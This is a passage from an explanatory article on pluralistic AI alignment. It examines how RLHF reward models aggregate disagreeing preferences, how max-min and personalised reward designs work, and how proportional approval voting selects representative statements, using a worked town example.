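| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
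| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. The Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes scores red 0.305 higher than blue, so it predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 per cent do. A language model trained with these scores from a neutral start, with a penalty strength of 0.1, would answer "red" about 95 per cent of the time.

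### Is red a failure or a compromise?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure because they think a model should return what a majority ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count more favourably, as a rule that rewards broad acceptability. Red is nobody's last choice, whereas blue is the last choice of two people in five. Halpern and colleagues also mention the usual criticism of the rule, that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

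Rankings alone can't show whether red or blue is better. Red is better on average if everyone loses the same amount of satisfaction with each step down the ranking, but blue is better if its supporters care much more about getting it than the other two care about avoiding it.

The Borda count is also less reliable at finding compromises than its defenders suggest. Suppose 60 residents want a response that supports the car-free centre without exemptions (A), 40 want one that opposes it (B), and everyone's second choice is a response that supports it with exemptions (C). A wins 120 comparisons, C wins 100 and B wins 80. A gets the top score even though 40 per cent of residents rank it last and nobody ranks C last.

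Strategic voting can change the result too. If the three people who prefer blue pretended to prefer green to red, blue would get 6, green 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Developers can change the voting rule unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues note that many replace the individual judgments on each pair of responses with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, and blue beats red by two to one. But this discards the minority's judgments even earlier, because a 60/40 split becomes 100/0 in the training data. The score difference then no longer reflects that anyone preferred the losing response.

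### How the choice of responses changes the winner

Green was nobody's first choice, but including it changed the winner from blue to red. If people had compared only red and blue, blue would have won three to two, and a language model trained the same way would have answered "blue" 98 per cent of the time. Red's advantage comes entirely from its 5–0 win over green. When annotators compare randomly sampled responses, red comes out ahead only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sample.

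In practice, a language model usually writes the responses that people compare, and it may write many versions of the same answer. Suppose the sample in the town example also contains a clumsier rewording of the compromise, C, which everyone likes slightly less than the original. C then wins 200 comparisons and A wins 180, so adding a worse copy makes the compromise the winner. Polis has a similar weakness, since rewordings of the exemption statement changed the residents' opinion groups.

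Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Adding a small number of near-duplicates then can't change the scores much, but somebody has to decide how to measure closeness. A measure might treat "Close the centre" and "close the centre, with exemptions" as nearly the same answer even if Dirk sees them as opposites.

A response can't win if it isn't among the options. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had written or edited most of the responses to reflect different values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or individual self-expression versus economic and physical security. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used another model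 to classify their answers.

People's choices varied widely within every country, but almost all the models' English answers were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41 per cent of people's scores lay in the range the models covered. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, four answers sampled from a model didn't include one that favoured tradition, or one that favoured security. Annotators who wanted such an answer could not have shown it, and their choices among the four would have looked like ordinary preferences.

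To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent. Models trained on these sets learned people's differing values better than models trained on answers from 21 separate models. The request adds answers that no change to the averaging could supply, although whoever writes it still influences which differences appear.

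### How much average welfare can pooling lose?

Comparisons record which response a person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled comparisons therefore teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which greatly harms the few who need it.

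Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit using only such comparisons, but that pooled training can when differences between people behave like random noise with the same spread for every response. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because opinions on the grant differ far more than opinions on other content.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how large the loss can be. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, people could have been three times as well off on average. In their model, each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A parameter β determines how consistently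 people choose the response they value more. When β is 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

If each person makes only one comparison and there are many responses, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5 this is 2.5. The reason is that a minority with strong preferences can cancel out a majority with weak ones. Suppose 20 per cent of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80 per cent value that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every response then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, although the minority's favourite provides 2.5 times as much average utility as any other.

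Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, the distortion of pooled reward training can't exceed the square of this formula, which is 6.4 for β = 5. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially as β rises. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which annotators mostly compare the first two with the third and rarely with each other. The scores then fit the common comparisons well but put the first two in the wrong order. If the starting model almost never produces the third response, the penalty restricts training to the first two, and the majority loses because training picks the one that appeals only to a tiny minority.

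This result depends on annotators seeing a mix of responses very different from the one the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the distortion can be when the two mixes are the same, which is closer to common practice.

*Nash learning* achieves the lowest possible distortion, which is 2.5 in the example. It skips the single score and trains a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model the penalty allows. But its distortion guarantee concerns average utility, and the method reserves nothing for minorities. With no penalty, it would answer "blue" every time in the colour example and A every time in the 60/40 example.

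### Whose preferences do current reward models match?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examines whose opinions existing reward models favour. Elle had seven open models score each possible answer to survey questions, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, with scores on the PRISM data ranging from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match with all respondents. But the models tended to match the same groups better. On the survey questions, the rankings of groups by how well each model matched them had an average correlation of 0.67 between models, which reached 0.91 for income groups. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and did worse for some religious groups and for people with more extreme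 political views.

That last result would follow if averaging favours the middle, but it may have a simpler explanation. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score will match a group with mixed opinions better than one whose members mostly agree. Elle's models also date from 2023.

An average can hide opposite biases. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that leading reward models preferred sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured stereotypical sentences about gender and occupations. These biases cancelled out, leaving an average near zero. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on a standard benchmark tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37).

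Developers usually build reward models from existing language models, and some of a reward model's values come from that starting model rather than from its annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to versions of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, and it persisted when they trained new reward models themselves. Even a perfectly representative panel of annotators would therefore not guarantee a representative score.

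### The case for averaging

Much disagreement in preference data is noise. In the MultiPref dataset, where two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of responses, Jha found that the experts disagreed with each other half the time. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) puts the average reliability of MultiPref's annotators at 0.646, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If one response is better and each person independently picks it 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 people will pick it 94 per cent of the time.

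Removing unreliable annotators isn't an easy alternative. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that neither demographics nor psychological traits usefully predicted who would answer inconsistently in two datasets. Inconsistency depended more on the combination of person and subject. A reliability score based on how often people agree with everyone else can also give a consistent dissenter the same low rating as a careless annotator.

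It is just as hard to prove that a particular disagreement is genuine. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) criticises majority labels in a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, but acknowledges that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could mean one annotator misread the post. A developer who preserved every such split would also retain many mistakes.

Averages can also be stable when individual judgments aren't. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of these comparisons, yet ranked the six language models in the dataset identically. The matching rankings are only limited support for averaging, because two of the models were so close that they had a 38 per cent chance of swapping places, and when Jha resampled the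 comparisons, the two pools' rankings differed 28 per cent of the time. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching pools would change the ranking 86 per cent of the time. Reward models also learn from individual comparisons, where the disagreements haven't cancelled out, though Jha didn't test how much this affects them.

The high agreement in OpenAI's exercise suggests that people share standards on many questions. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, scores had a single peak around "balanced", so a balanced default would suit many people reasonably well, though it would leave out the substantial number at the edges.

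A single model is also easier to test and hold to account than thousands of personalised ones. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous because people with the most extreme preferences would gain the most influence.

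These arguments are strongest for questions with a better answer that most people would recognise on reflection, such as whether a response contains an error. They are weaker for the exemption, where Dirk and Els would each give the same answer however often they were asked. Developers can't use pooled comparisons to tell the two kinds of question apart. They would have to record who made each judgment and ask each person more than once. With that information, they could also try reward models with separate scores for different groups, or train for the group that a shared score serves worst.

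## Can a reward model keep different preferences apart?

A developer who knows who made each judgment can train several reward models, one for each group of people, instead of a single model. The developer may already know the groups, such as countries, or may have software find them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) finds them with a procedure much like k-means. The developer chooses the number of reward models. The software assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

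In their test, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators, half with one set of preferences and half with another, and the software had sorted them all correctly after four rounds. This was an easy case, because there were two kinds of annotator and the software was set to find two. Like k-means, it would return the requested number of clusters even if no such groups existed.

When the two groups in the same simulation were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices 67 per cent of the time and the second's 70 per cent. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model predicted the majority's choices 72 per cent of the time but the minority's only 42 per cent, which is worse than random guessing.

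Training a separate reward model for each cluster keeps preferences apart when people differ on most questions. It helps less with a crosscutting minority, whose members agree on one question but differ on others, because each person stays in the same cluster for every question. Dirk and Els both want an exemption, but if most prompts concerned the car-free centre, the software would put Dirk with the centre's supporters and Els with its opponents. Each cluster's reward model would then pool their wish for an exemption with other people's views, just as a single model does.

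Later work still relies on clusters. *P-GenRM* (2026) applies k-means to numerical summaries of users' preferences and uses the resulting types to fill in for new users who have given little feedback. A new user with an unusual combination of views would start with the preferences of whichever type seemed nearest. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also favours keeping preferences separate, but tests the idea with clusters fixed in advance.

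### Training for the worst-off group

Several reward models still leave open how one language model should behave. Chakraborty and colleagues use *max-min* training, which looks for the model that maximises

(lowest average reward of any group) − λ × (divergence from the starting model)

At each step, the software finds the group whose reward model gives the current responses the lowest average score, and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

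On 50 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the max-min model's answers to the untrained model's 57.5 per cent of the time when judging for one simulated group and 60 per cent when judging for the other. A model trained on a single reward, from data in which the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, scored 55 and 45 per cent. With so few prompts, chance could explain the minority's 15-point gain in one dataset, but the minority did better under max-min in all three datasets. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. A short, positive review satisfies both groups, so that experiment doesn't show what happens when preferences conflict.

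*MPO* (2025) notes that max-min training needs several reward models and computationally intensive reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

Max-min training also compares average rewards across groups, which pairwise choices can't determine. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions. But it raises that group's average reward by 5, so the group may never count as the worst off. A developer has to choose a zero point for each group's scores before the training can protect the worst-off group.

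Even with comparable scores, the protection depends on how someone draws the groups, as in fair PCA. In the town of 120 people, 40 want the exemption for drivers with limited mobility. Suppose a resident gets 1 if an answer matches their view of the exemption and 0 if it doesn't, and that λ is zero. The table shows what max-min training would do.

| How the residents are grouped | Share of each group wanting the exemption | Answers that include it |
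|---|---|---|
| Its supporters and its opponents | 100% and 0% | 50% |
| Two groups with the same mix of views | 33% and 33% | 0% |
| Opinion groups A and B | 25% and 50% | Anything from 0 to 50% |

In the first row, the 40 supporters get half of the answers, and they would get half even if there were only three of them. In the second row they get none, because both groups are better off on average without the exemption. In the third, group B is evenly split, so it does equally well either way, and group A is no worse off than B as long as at most half of the answers include the exemption. Every share from zero to half therefore scores the same under max-min training.

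### Groups that overlap

Adding more groups isn't enough if each group is protected separately. Suppose a town has equal numbers of young drivers, old drivers, young cyclists and old cyclists, and a model gives good answers only to young drivers and old cyclists. Half the people in each broader group (young, old, drivers and cyclists) get good answers. An audit comparing those four groups would find no difference between them, even though old drivers and young cyclists never get a good answer.

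Researchers who study classifiers call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness methods often pass tests on single attributes while treating groups defined by combinations of attributes very differently. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) counts 2^*d* combinations for *d* binary attributes, which is more than a million for 20 attributes.

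Checking subgroups one by one is impractical, so auditors search for the worst-treated one. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that this search is equivalent to the known problem of learning a rule that predicts somewhat better than guessing. That problem is hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often solve it. Stronger guarantees are harder to achieve. *Multicalibration* requires a model's predicted probabilities to be accurate within each of many overlapping groups, and *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls it practically infeasible when there are more than a few possible outcomes.

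*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies this line of research to preference training. Its method keeps one mix of responses for each named group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for all the groups they belong to. Each user in the training data makes one comparison, which updates the mixes of all their groups.

With enough data, the method achieves the best possible limit on distortion for every named group. Distortion is the worst-case loss of average benefit, which Gölz and colleagues calculated for a whole population. The number of comparisons the method needs rises slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group is 1 per cent of the population, the method therefore needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as it would if that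 group were 10 per cent.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have given 8 per cent more satisfaction than the new method, and 28 per cent more than Nash learning applied to the whole population. The gap was only 12 per cent for an equal mix of the four coffees, which requires no training, so learning what the whole population liked had left some groups worse off than no learning would have.

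The method works on a fixed list of responses to one prompt, so it can't yet train a whole language model. It also requires a list of groups before training, and each user's group memberships before it answers them. Dirk and Els would benefit if "people who want the exemption" were one of the listed groups and something in their accounts showed that they belonged to it. Otherwise the guarantee covers their age groups and genders but not their shared opinion.

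### Four ways to combine countries' preferences

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared max-min with other rules for combining rewards in *federated* training, in which each group keeps its data and sends only rewards to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. A small language model ranked the possible answers to survey questions by how much a typical group would prefer them. Each country's reward model then scored the ranking, and the server combined the scores.

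Three of the rules use the lowest, average and highest score, respectively. The fourth adapts by giving more weight to countries the model has matched poorly so far. A country whose past alignment is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. When countries' scores are similar, this rule uses a plain average.

The table gives the results when the reward was the share of answers in the correct position, with higher positions counting more. The fairness index is 1 when every country gets the same score.

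| Rule | Fairness index | Average alignment | Lowest country's alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Lowest score | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| No preference training | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The adaptive rule had the best fairness and the best average score. Srewa and colleagues also credit it with the best result for the worst-served country, but the 0.61 they cite is the average score in their table. Of the four rules, plain averaging gave the worst-served country its best result, and max-min, the rule designed to protect it, gave it the worst. These results show that trying to raise the lowest score doesn't guarantee a higher one. They don't establish that max-min fails, because the differences are small and Srewa and colleagues don't report how much they would vary if the training were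 repeated.

A high fairness index doesn't show that the model serves the countries well either, because the index would be 1 if the model matched every country equally badly. When the task was to predict the percentage choosing each answer, every rule that used the distance between predicted and actual percentages as the reward had an index of 0.98 or 0.99 for that distance, so the choice among these rules hardly affected the index. Each country counted as one group with one set of percentages, so none of the rules could protect a minority spread across all the countries.

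### A set of weights for each person

Another design avoids groups by giving each person their own weights on a few shared scales:

score for person *u* = *w*₁ᵤ × *s*₁ + *w*₂ᵤ × *s*₂ + …

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are a response's positions on the scales, which the software learns from everybody's comparisons, and the weights show how much person *u* cares about each scale. If one scale measured restrictions on cars and the other measured access for people with limited mobility, Dirk's weights could be 1 and 1, and Els's could be −1 and 1. In principle, this design can represent a crosscutting minority exactly.

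Methods differ in how they find the weights. According to *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), PAL, PReF and LoRe fit them to a person's labelled comparisons, while VPL uses a neural network to infer a description of the person from the same comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a range of plausible weights for a new user, because a few choices aren't enough to determine them. LoRe also allows no negative weights, so to represent Els it would need a separate scale for opposition to car restrictions.

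The most careful recent test found no benefit from personal weights. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They applied this to PRISM and to Community Alignment, the dataset from Zhang and colleagues' survey. In both, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than those of another person picked at random. On Community Alignment, the shared part alone was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model, and removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

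The result was the same even for people with at least 200 comparisons. For 60 people the model hadn't seen in training, predictions were 1.2 points worse with personal weights learned from five comparisons than with the shared weights.

Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find personal preferences when they existed. In a simulation of 60 people who often disagreed, one set of weights for everyone predicted 52 per cent of choices, while personal weights predicted 91 per cent. When they planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. These checks show that the method can detect strong preferences, but it could still miss weaker ones, or ones that the features can't express. The features came from a reward model with a single score, which may not separate responses in the ways that matter to people who disagree. Zhang and colleagues found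 wide variation in what people chose, so it is more likely that this method missed their differences than that they had none.

The test also uncovered a serious error in earlier evidence. LoRe's published code formatted preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred response by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the reward model it started from.

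### A few shared rewards without names

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of weighted reward models without trying to find out who holds which view. They aim for *pairwise calibration*, which means that if 60 per cent of annotators prefer response A to response B, reward models with 60 per cent of the total weight should score A higher. They train the first model on the observed percentages, then train each new one on the remaining error and readjust the weights.

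Fitting a set of reward models to the percentage of annotators who prefer each response requires several people to judge the same pair, but not a record of who they were. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of people. In tests on four datasets, two to four reward models matched the annotators' percentages better than any single reward model could, and improvement slowed after about six.

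That comparison treats a single reward model as an all-or-nothing vote for the majority's choice, but a Bradley-Terry model can also represent a 60/40 split as a difference between scores. The mixture's advantage comes from how the rewards are used in training, not from recording more about each pair. Training one language model on one score can turn 60 per cent support for an answer into a 98 per cent chance of producing it, whereas training a separate language model on each reward keeps the minority's answer available from some of them.

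Different mixtures can fit the same percentages. Suppose half of the annotators want the exemption and half want night buses. This could mean that half want both and half want neither, or that half want only the exemption and the other half want only the buses. A mixture of two reward models can match the percentages perfectly in either case, so the data can't show which is right. If the software picks the wrong mixture, each language model will express a combination of views that nobody holds, which is another form of the artificial camp. Halpern and colleagues accept this ambiguity and aim to find any mixture that fits, whether or not it is the true one.

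They also prove that developers can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with only a limited loss of calibration. This guards against extreme behaviour, but it could also remove models that represent a small minority who disagree with the population on most questions.

### PCA on preference data

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, use PCA to get many reward functions from ordinary comparisons. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models. A language or reward model converts each response into a long list of numbers, its features. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected response's features from the preferred response's. PCA then finds the main axes of these differences, and each axis becomes a *head*, a separate way of scoring responses.

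Luo and colleagues applied this to 550,000 comparisons and kept the first 100 heads. To adapt to a new user, the software measures how well each head predicts a few of that user's choices and gives more weight to the more accurate heads.

Their argument for PCA starts from ordinary reward training. Let *z* be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and let *w* be the direction that training looks for. Training maximises the average of log σ(*w*·*z*) minus a penalty λ‖*w*‖², so at the best *w*

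average of [1 − σ(*w*·*z*)] *z* = 2λ*w*

Luo and colleagues centre the differences so that their average is zero, and replace 1 − σ(*x*) with ½ + *cx*, which is accurate for small *x*. The ½ then drops out, leaving

*c*Σ*w* = 2λ*w*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. PCA's axes, the eigenvectors of Σ, satisfy an equation of this form, with their variances as the eigenvalues. Luo and colleagues conclude that reward training and PCA are related, though not equivalent.

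But they leave *c* as an unspecified constant, and its sign undoes the argument. The function 1 − σ(*x*) falls as *x* rises, with a slope of −¼ at zero. Putting in *c* = −¼ gives

Σ*w* = −8λ*w*

No axis can have a negative variance, so the only solution is *w* = 0. Zero is also the exact optimum for centred data, so this result doesn't come from the approximation. The claim is even further off if the length of *w* is fixed at 1 instead of penalised. The objective is then approximately −log 2 minus one eighth of the variance along *w*, so it is highest on the axis with the *least* variance, which PCA would choose last.

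The problem is that centring removes the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, which shows what people tend to prefer. If the average μ stays in, the same approximation gives

*w* = 2(*M* + 8λ*I*)⁻¹μ

where *M* is the average of *zz*ᵀ and *I* is the identity matrix. Training therefore follows the average difference and gives less weight to directions in which the differences vary a lot, whereas PCA looks for exactly those directions. Suppose people always choose the politer of two responses, by the same margin, and don't care about length, which varies widely. Politeness then predicts every choice and length predicts none, but PCA on the centred differences puts length first and finds no variance in politeness at all.

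The PCA axes also don't depend on which response in each pair people chose. If every annotator had made the opposite choices, every difference would change sign and the axes would stay the same. The heads therefore describe how responses differ, and only the new user's few labelled choices show which differences matter to that user.

### What the heads can do

Heads found this way can still be useful. The table compares the best of the 100 heads with a single trained head on features from Gemma-2B, a small reward model.

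| Test | Single trained head | Best PCA head |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, a general test of reward models | 0.733 | 0.735 |
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 |

The first head scored best on the general test. The features probably contributed to its score, because they came from a model that developers had already trained to tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

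The scores for humour and user-friendliness are too high, because Luo and colleagues picked the best head for each attribute using the same test items they used to score it. If the outputs of 100 heads were random, the best head would typically get about 64 per cent of an attribute's 80-odd items right. Selection alone doesn't explain a score of 96 per cent, but a fair estimate would need items that weren't used to pick the heads.

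A second experiment comes closer to that. For each of five attributes, including humour and user-friendliness, the software used five labelled comparisons to weight the heads. Luo and colleagues also tried 100 heads pointing in random directions. The table gives average accuracy with features from three models.

| Heads | Gemma-2B reward model | Llama3-8B reward model | Gemma-2-9B language model |
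|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained head | 0.714 | 0.844 | 0.746 |
| 100 random heads | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.630 |
| 100 PCA heads | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.796 |

With Gemma-2B, random heads achieved almost three quarters of the improvement, so most of it came from having many heads and a few labelled examples. With the other two models, random heads of this kind did worse than the single head and PCA heads did better. PCA seems to find useful directions, though the derivation doesn't explain why.

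The "users" in these experiments were attributes such as humour, not people. The training data combined human judgments with labels from GPT models and didn't record who made each choice. PCA on a vote matrix favours large divisions, but it can at least place people on a map. That isn't possible with this data, so a head that rewards humour shows that some responses are funnier than others without showing that a group of people wants funny responses.

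The label given to a head is also uncertain. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting examples of the same six concepts, then compared the directions that each model's examples produced. On a scale from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite), the two directions scored 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition.

### Which aims do these designs serve?

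The designs suit different aims of pluralistic alignment, and each has its own cost.

| Design | Needs to know who judged? | Aim it can serve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each group | Yes | Steerable, by group | Somebody has to draw the groups |
| Max-min training of one model | Yes | None directly, since it seeks a compromise | Unlisted minorities get no protection |
| Weights for each person | Yes | Steerable, by person | Labelled choices from every user |
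| Mixture of a few rewards | No | All three | May combine views that nobody holds together |
| PCA heads | Only for the new user | Steerable, by attribute | Heads may not match anyone's values |

A mixture can serve all three aims, depending on how developers use it. The system can show answers from every model in the mixture, which is the Overton aim. It can also let the user choose a model, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. Random selection is distributional only if the weights reflect how many people hold each view. Wu and Bodhwani point out that with equal weights, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed.

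They also distinguish personalisation from pluralism, since predicting one user's preferences accurately doesn't show that a system covers the range of views in a population.

Personalisation needs data that few people provide. In Luo and colleagues' tests, adaptation was unstable with three labelled comparisons and levelled off after about 15 comparisons on the general benchmark. Those comparisons all concerned the attribute being tested, but a real user's first 15 choices might include none about disabled drivers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* reports that a ranking method matched VPL, the strongest method with shared scales in the paper's tests, on three recommendation datasets. The ranking method used no labelled comparisons from individual users, but it still relied on their histories.

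According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), personalised reward models generally rely on persistent user identifiers or logs of past interactions. This puts users' privacy at risk, since a record of someone's choices about parking and access could reveal a disability they never mentioned. Federated training keeps the raw data away from the central server, but whoever runs each group's reward model still has to hold that data.

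Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of shared rewards partly because personalisation can reinforce existing views, although a user who always picks the closest reward will still get mostly answers that match their views. If personal weights worked perfectly, Dirk and Els would each get answers that supported the exemption, but neither would learn that the other agreed. The town would still have no record that a third of its residents wanted the exemption.

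## Can a summary represent people fairly without sorting them into groups?

A published list of statements, with no map or opinion groups, could record that a third of the town wants an exemption. The difficulty is choosing which statements to list. Polis shows those with the most support among the people who saw them. As Halpern and colleagues point out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, if 51 per cent of participants agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another, only the first set will appear. Polis also lists statements that are typical of each opinion group, but this helps a minority only if the software has put it in its own group.

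Halpern and colleagues treat the task as an election. The statements are candidates, "agree" votes are approvals, and the list is a committee that should represent the voters.

### Who has a claim to a place?

*Justified representation* sets a minimum standard for such a list. If *n* people vote and the list has *k* places, each place corresponds to *n*/*k* people. Whenever at least *n*/*k* people all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve something on the list. With 1,000 people and ten places, this applies to any 100 people who all approve the same statement, even if they disagree about everything else.

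Fair PCA and max-min training protect only the groups that somebody lists in advance. Justified representation covers every large enough group, including crosscutting minorities that nobody has noticed. An analyst can check it easily by counting, for each statement left off the list, the people who approve it but nothing on the list. The list fails if any count reaches *n*/*k*.

But the guarantee is weak. One satisfied member is enough to meet a whole group's claim. A group of 99 people gets no guarantee, even if all its members agree, and neither does a group of 300 unless at least 100 of them approve the same statement.

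Suppose the six residents' list has three places. Two people are then enough for a claim, so Dirk and Els have one. A list with the closure, the parking charges and the night buses satisfies their claim because Dirk approves all three, even though Els approves none of them and the exemption is missing. This problem is especially likely to affect crosscutting minorities because their members also belong to larger camps, so some of them will usually approve something else on the list.

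Els and Frank, the bloc minority, have no claim because they don't approve any statement in common, even though they both oppose the closure and the charges. They would have a claim if somebody submitted "Keep the centre open to cars" and they both approved it.

*Extended justified representation* gives larger groups a stronger guarantee. If at least ℓ × *n*/*k* people all approve the same ℓ statements, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ statements on the list. For example, if 300 people out of 1,000 all approve the same three statements, at least one of them must approve at least three of the ten selected. This doesn't help Dirk and Els, who share only one approved statement.

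### Two ways to choose the list

*Proportional approval voting* always satisfies the extended version. Each person contributes 1 point for the first statement on the list that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The list with the highest total wins. Adding a statement contributes fewer points for a supporter who already approves several others on the list than for one who approves none.

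*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli et al., 2025) gives an example in which 60 people approve one set of ten statements and 40 approve a different set of ten. If the ten statements with the most approvals are chosen, all ten come from the majority's set. Proportional approval voting instead gives 1 point for the first chosen statement a person approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. It chooses six statements from the majority's set and four from the minority's. The majority's sixth statement adds 60/6 = 10 points and the minority's fourth adds 40/4 = 10, while a seventh for the majority would add only about 8.6 and a fifth for the minority only 8.

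*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* has a different aim, *coverage*, which means that as many people as possible approve at least one statement on the list. Once a person approves one statement, a second adds nothing to coverage. The table applies both rules to the six residents.

| List of three | Total approvals | Proportional approval score | Residents covered |
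|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, charges, buses | 12 | 8.00 | 5 |
| Closure, exemption, buses | 10 | 7.83 | 6 |
| Charges, exemption, buses | 10 | 7.83 | 6 |
| Closure, charges, exemption | 10 | 7.33 | 5 |

Proportional approval voting narrowly leaves out the exemption. Once the closure and the buses are on the list, the charges add a third of a point each for Anna, Bram and Dirk and half a point for Carla, for a total of 1.5. The exemption adds a third of a point for Dirk and a full point for Els, for a total of 1.33. One more resident with the same views as Els would reverse the result.

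The coverage rule includes the exemption, but only because Els approves nothing else. If she also wanted night buses, the closure and the buses would cover everyone, and adding the exemption would cover nobody new, even though she and Dirk would agree about it as much as before. Both rules protect people who would otherwise have little on the list, which is different from protecting the opinions they share.

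Repetition has less influence under proportional approval voting than on a Polis map. Adding two rewordings of the exemption rearranged the residents' opinion groups, but it doesn't change which list wins. Rewordings could still matter for larger groups, because three versions of one idea count as three shared statements under the extended guarantee.

### What if most votes are missing?

These rules assume that everyone has voted on every statement. Halpern and colleagues report that participants in the Uber consultation voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 statements, though the total number of votes implies an average of about 26.

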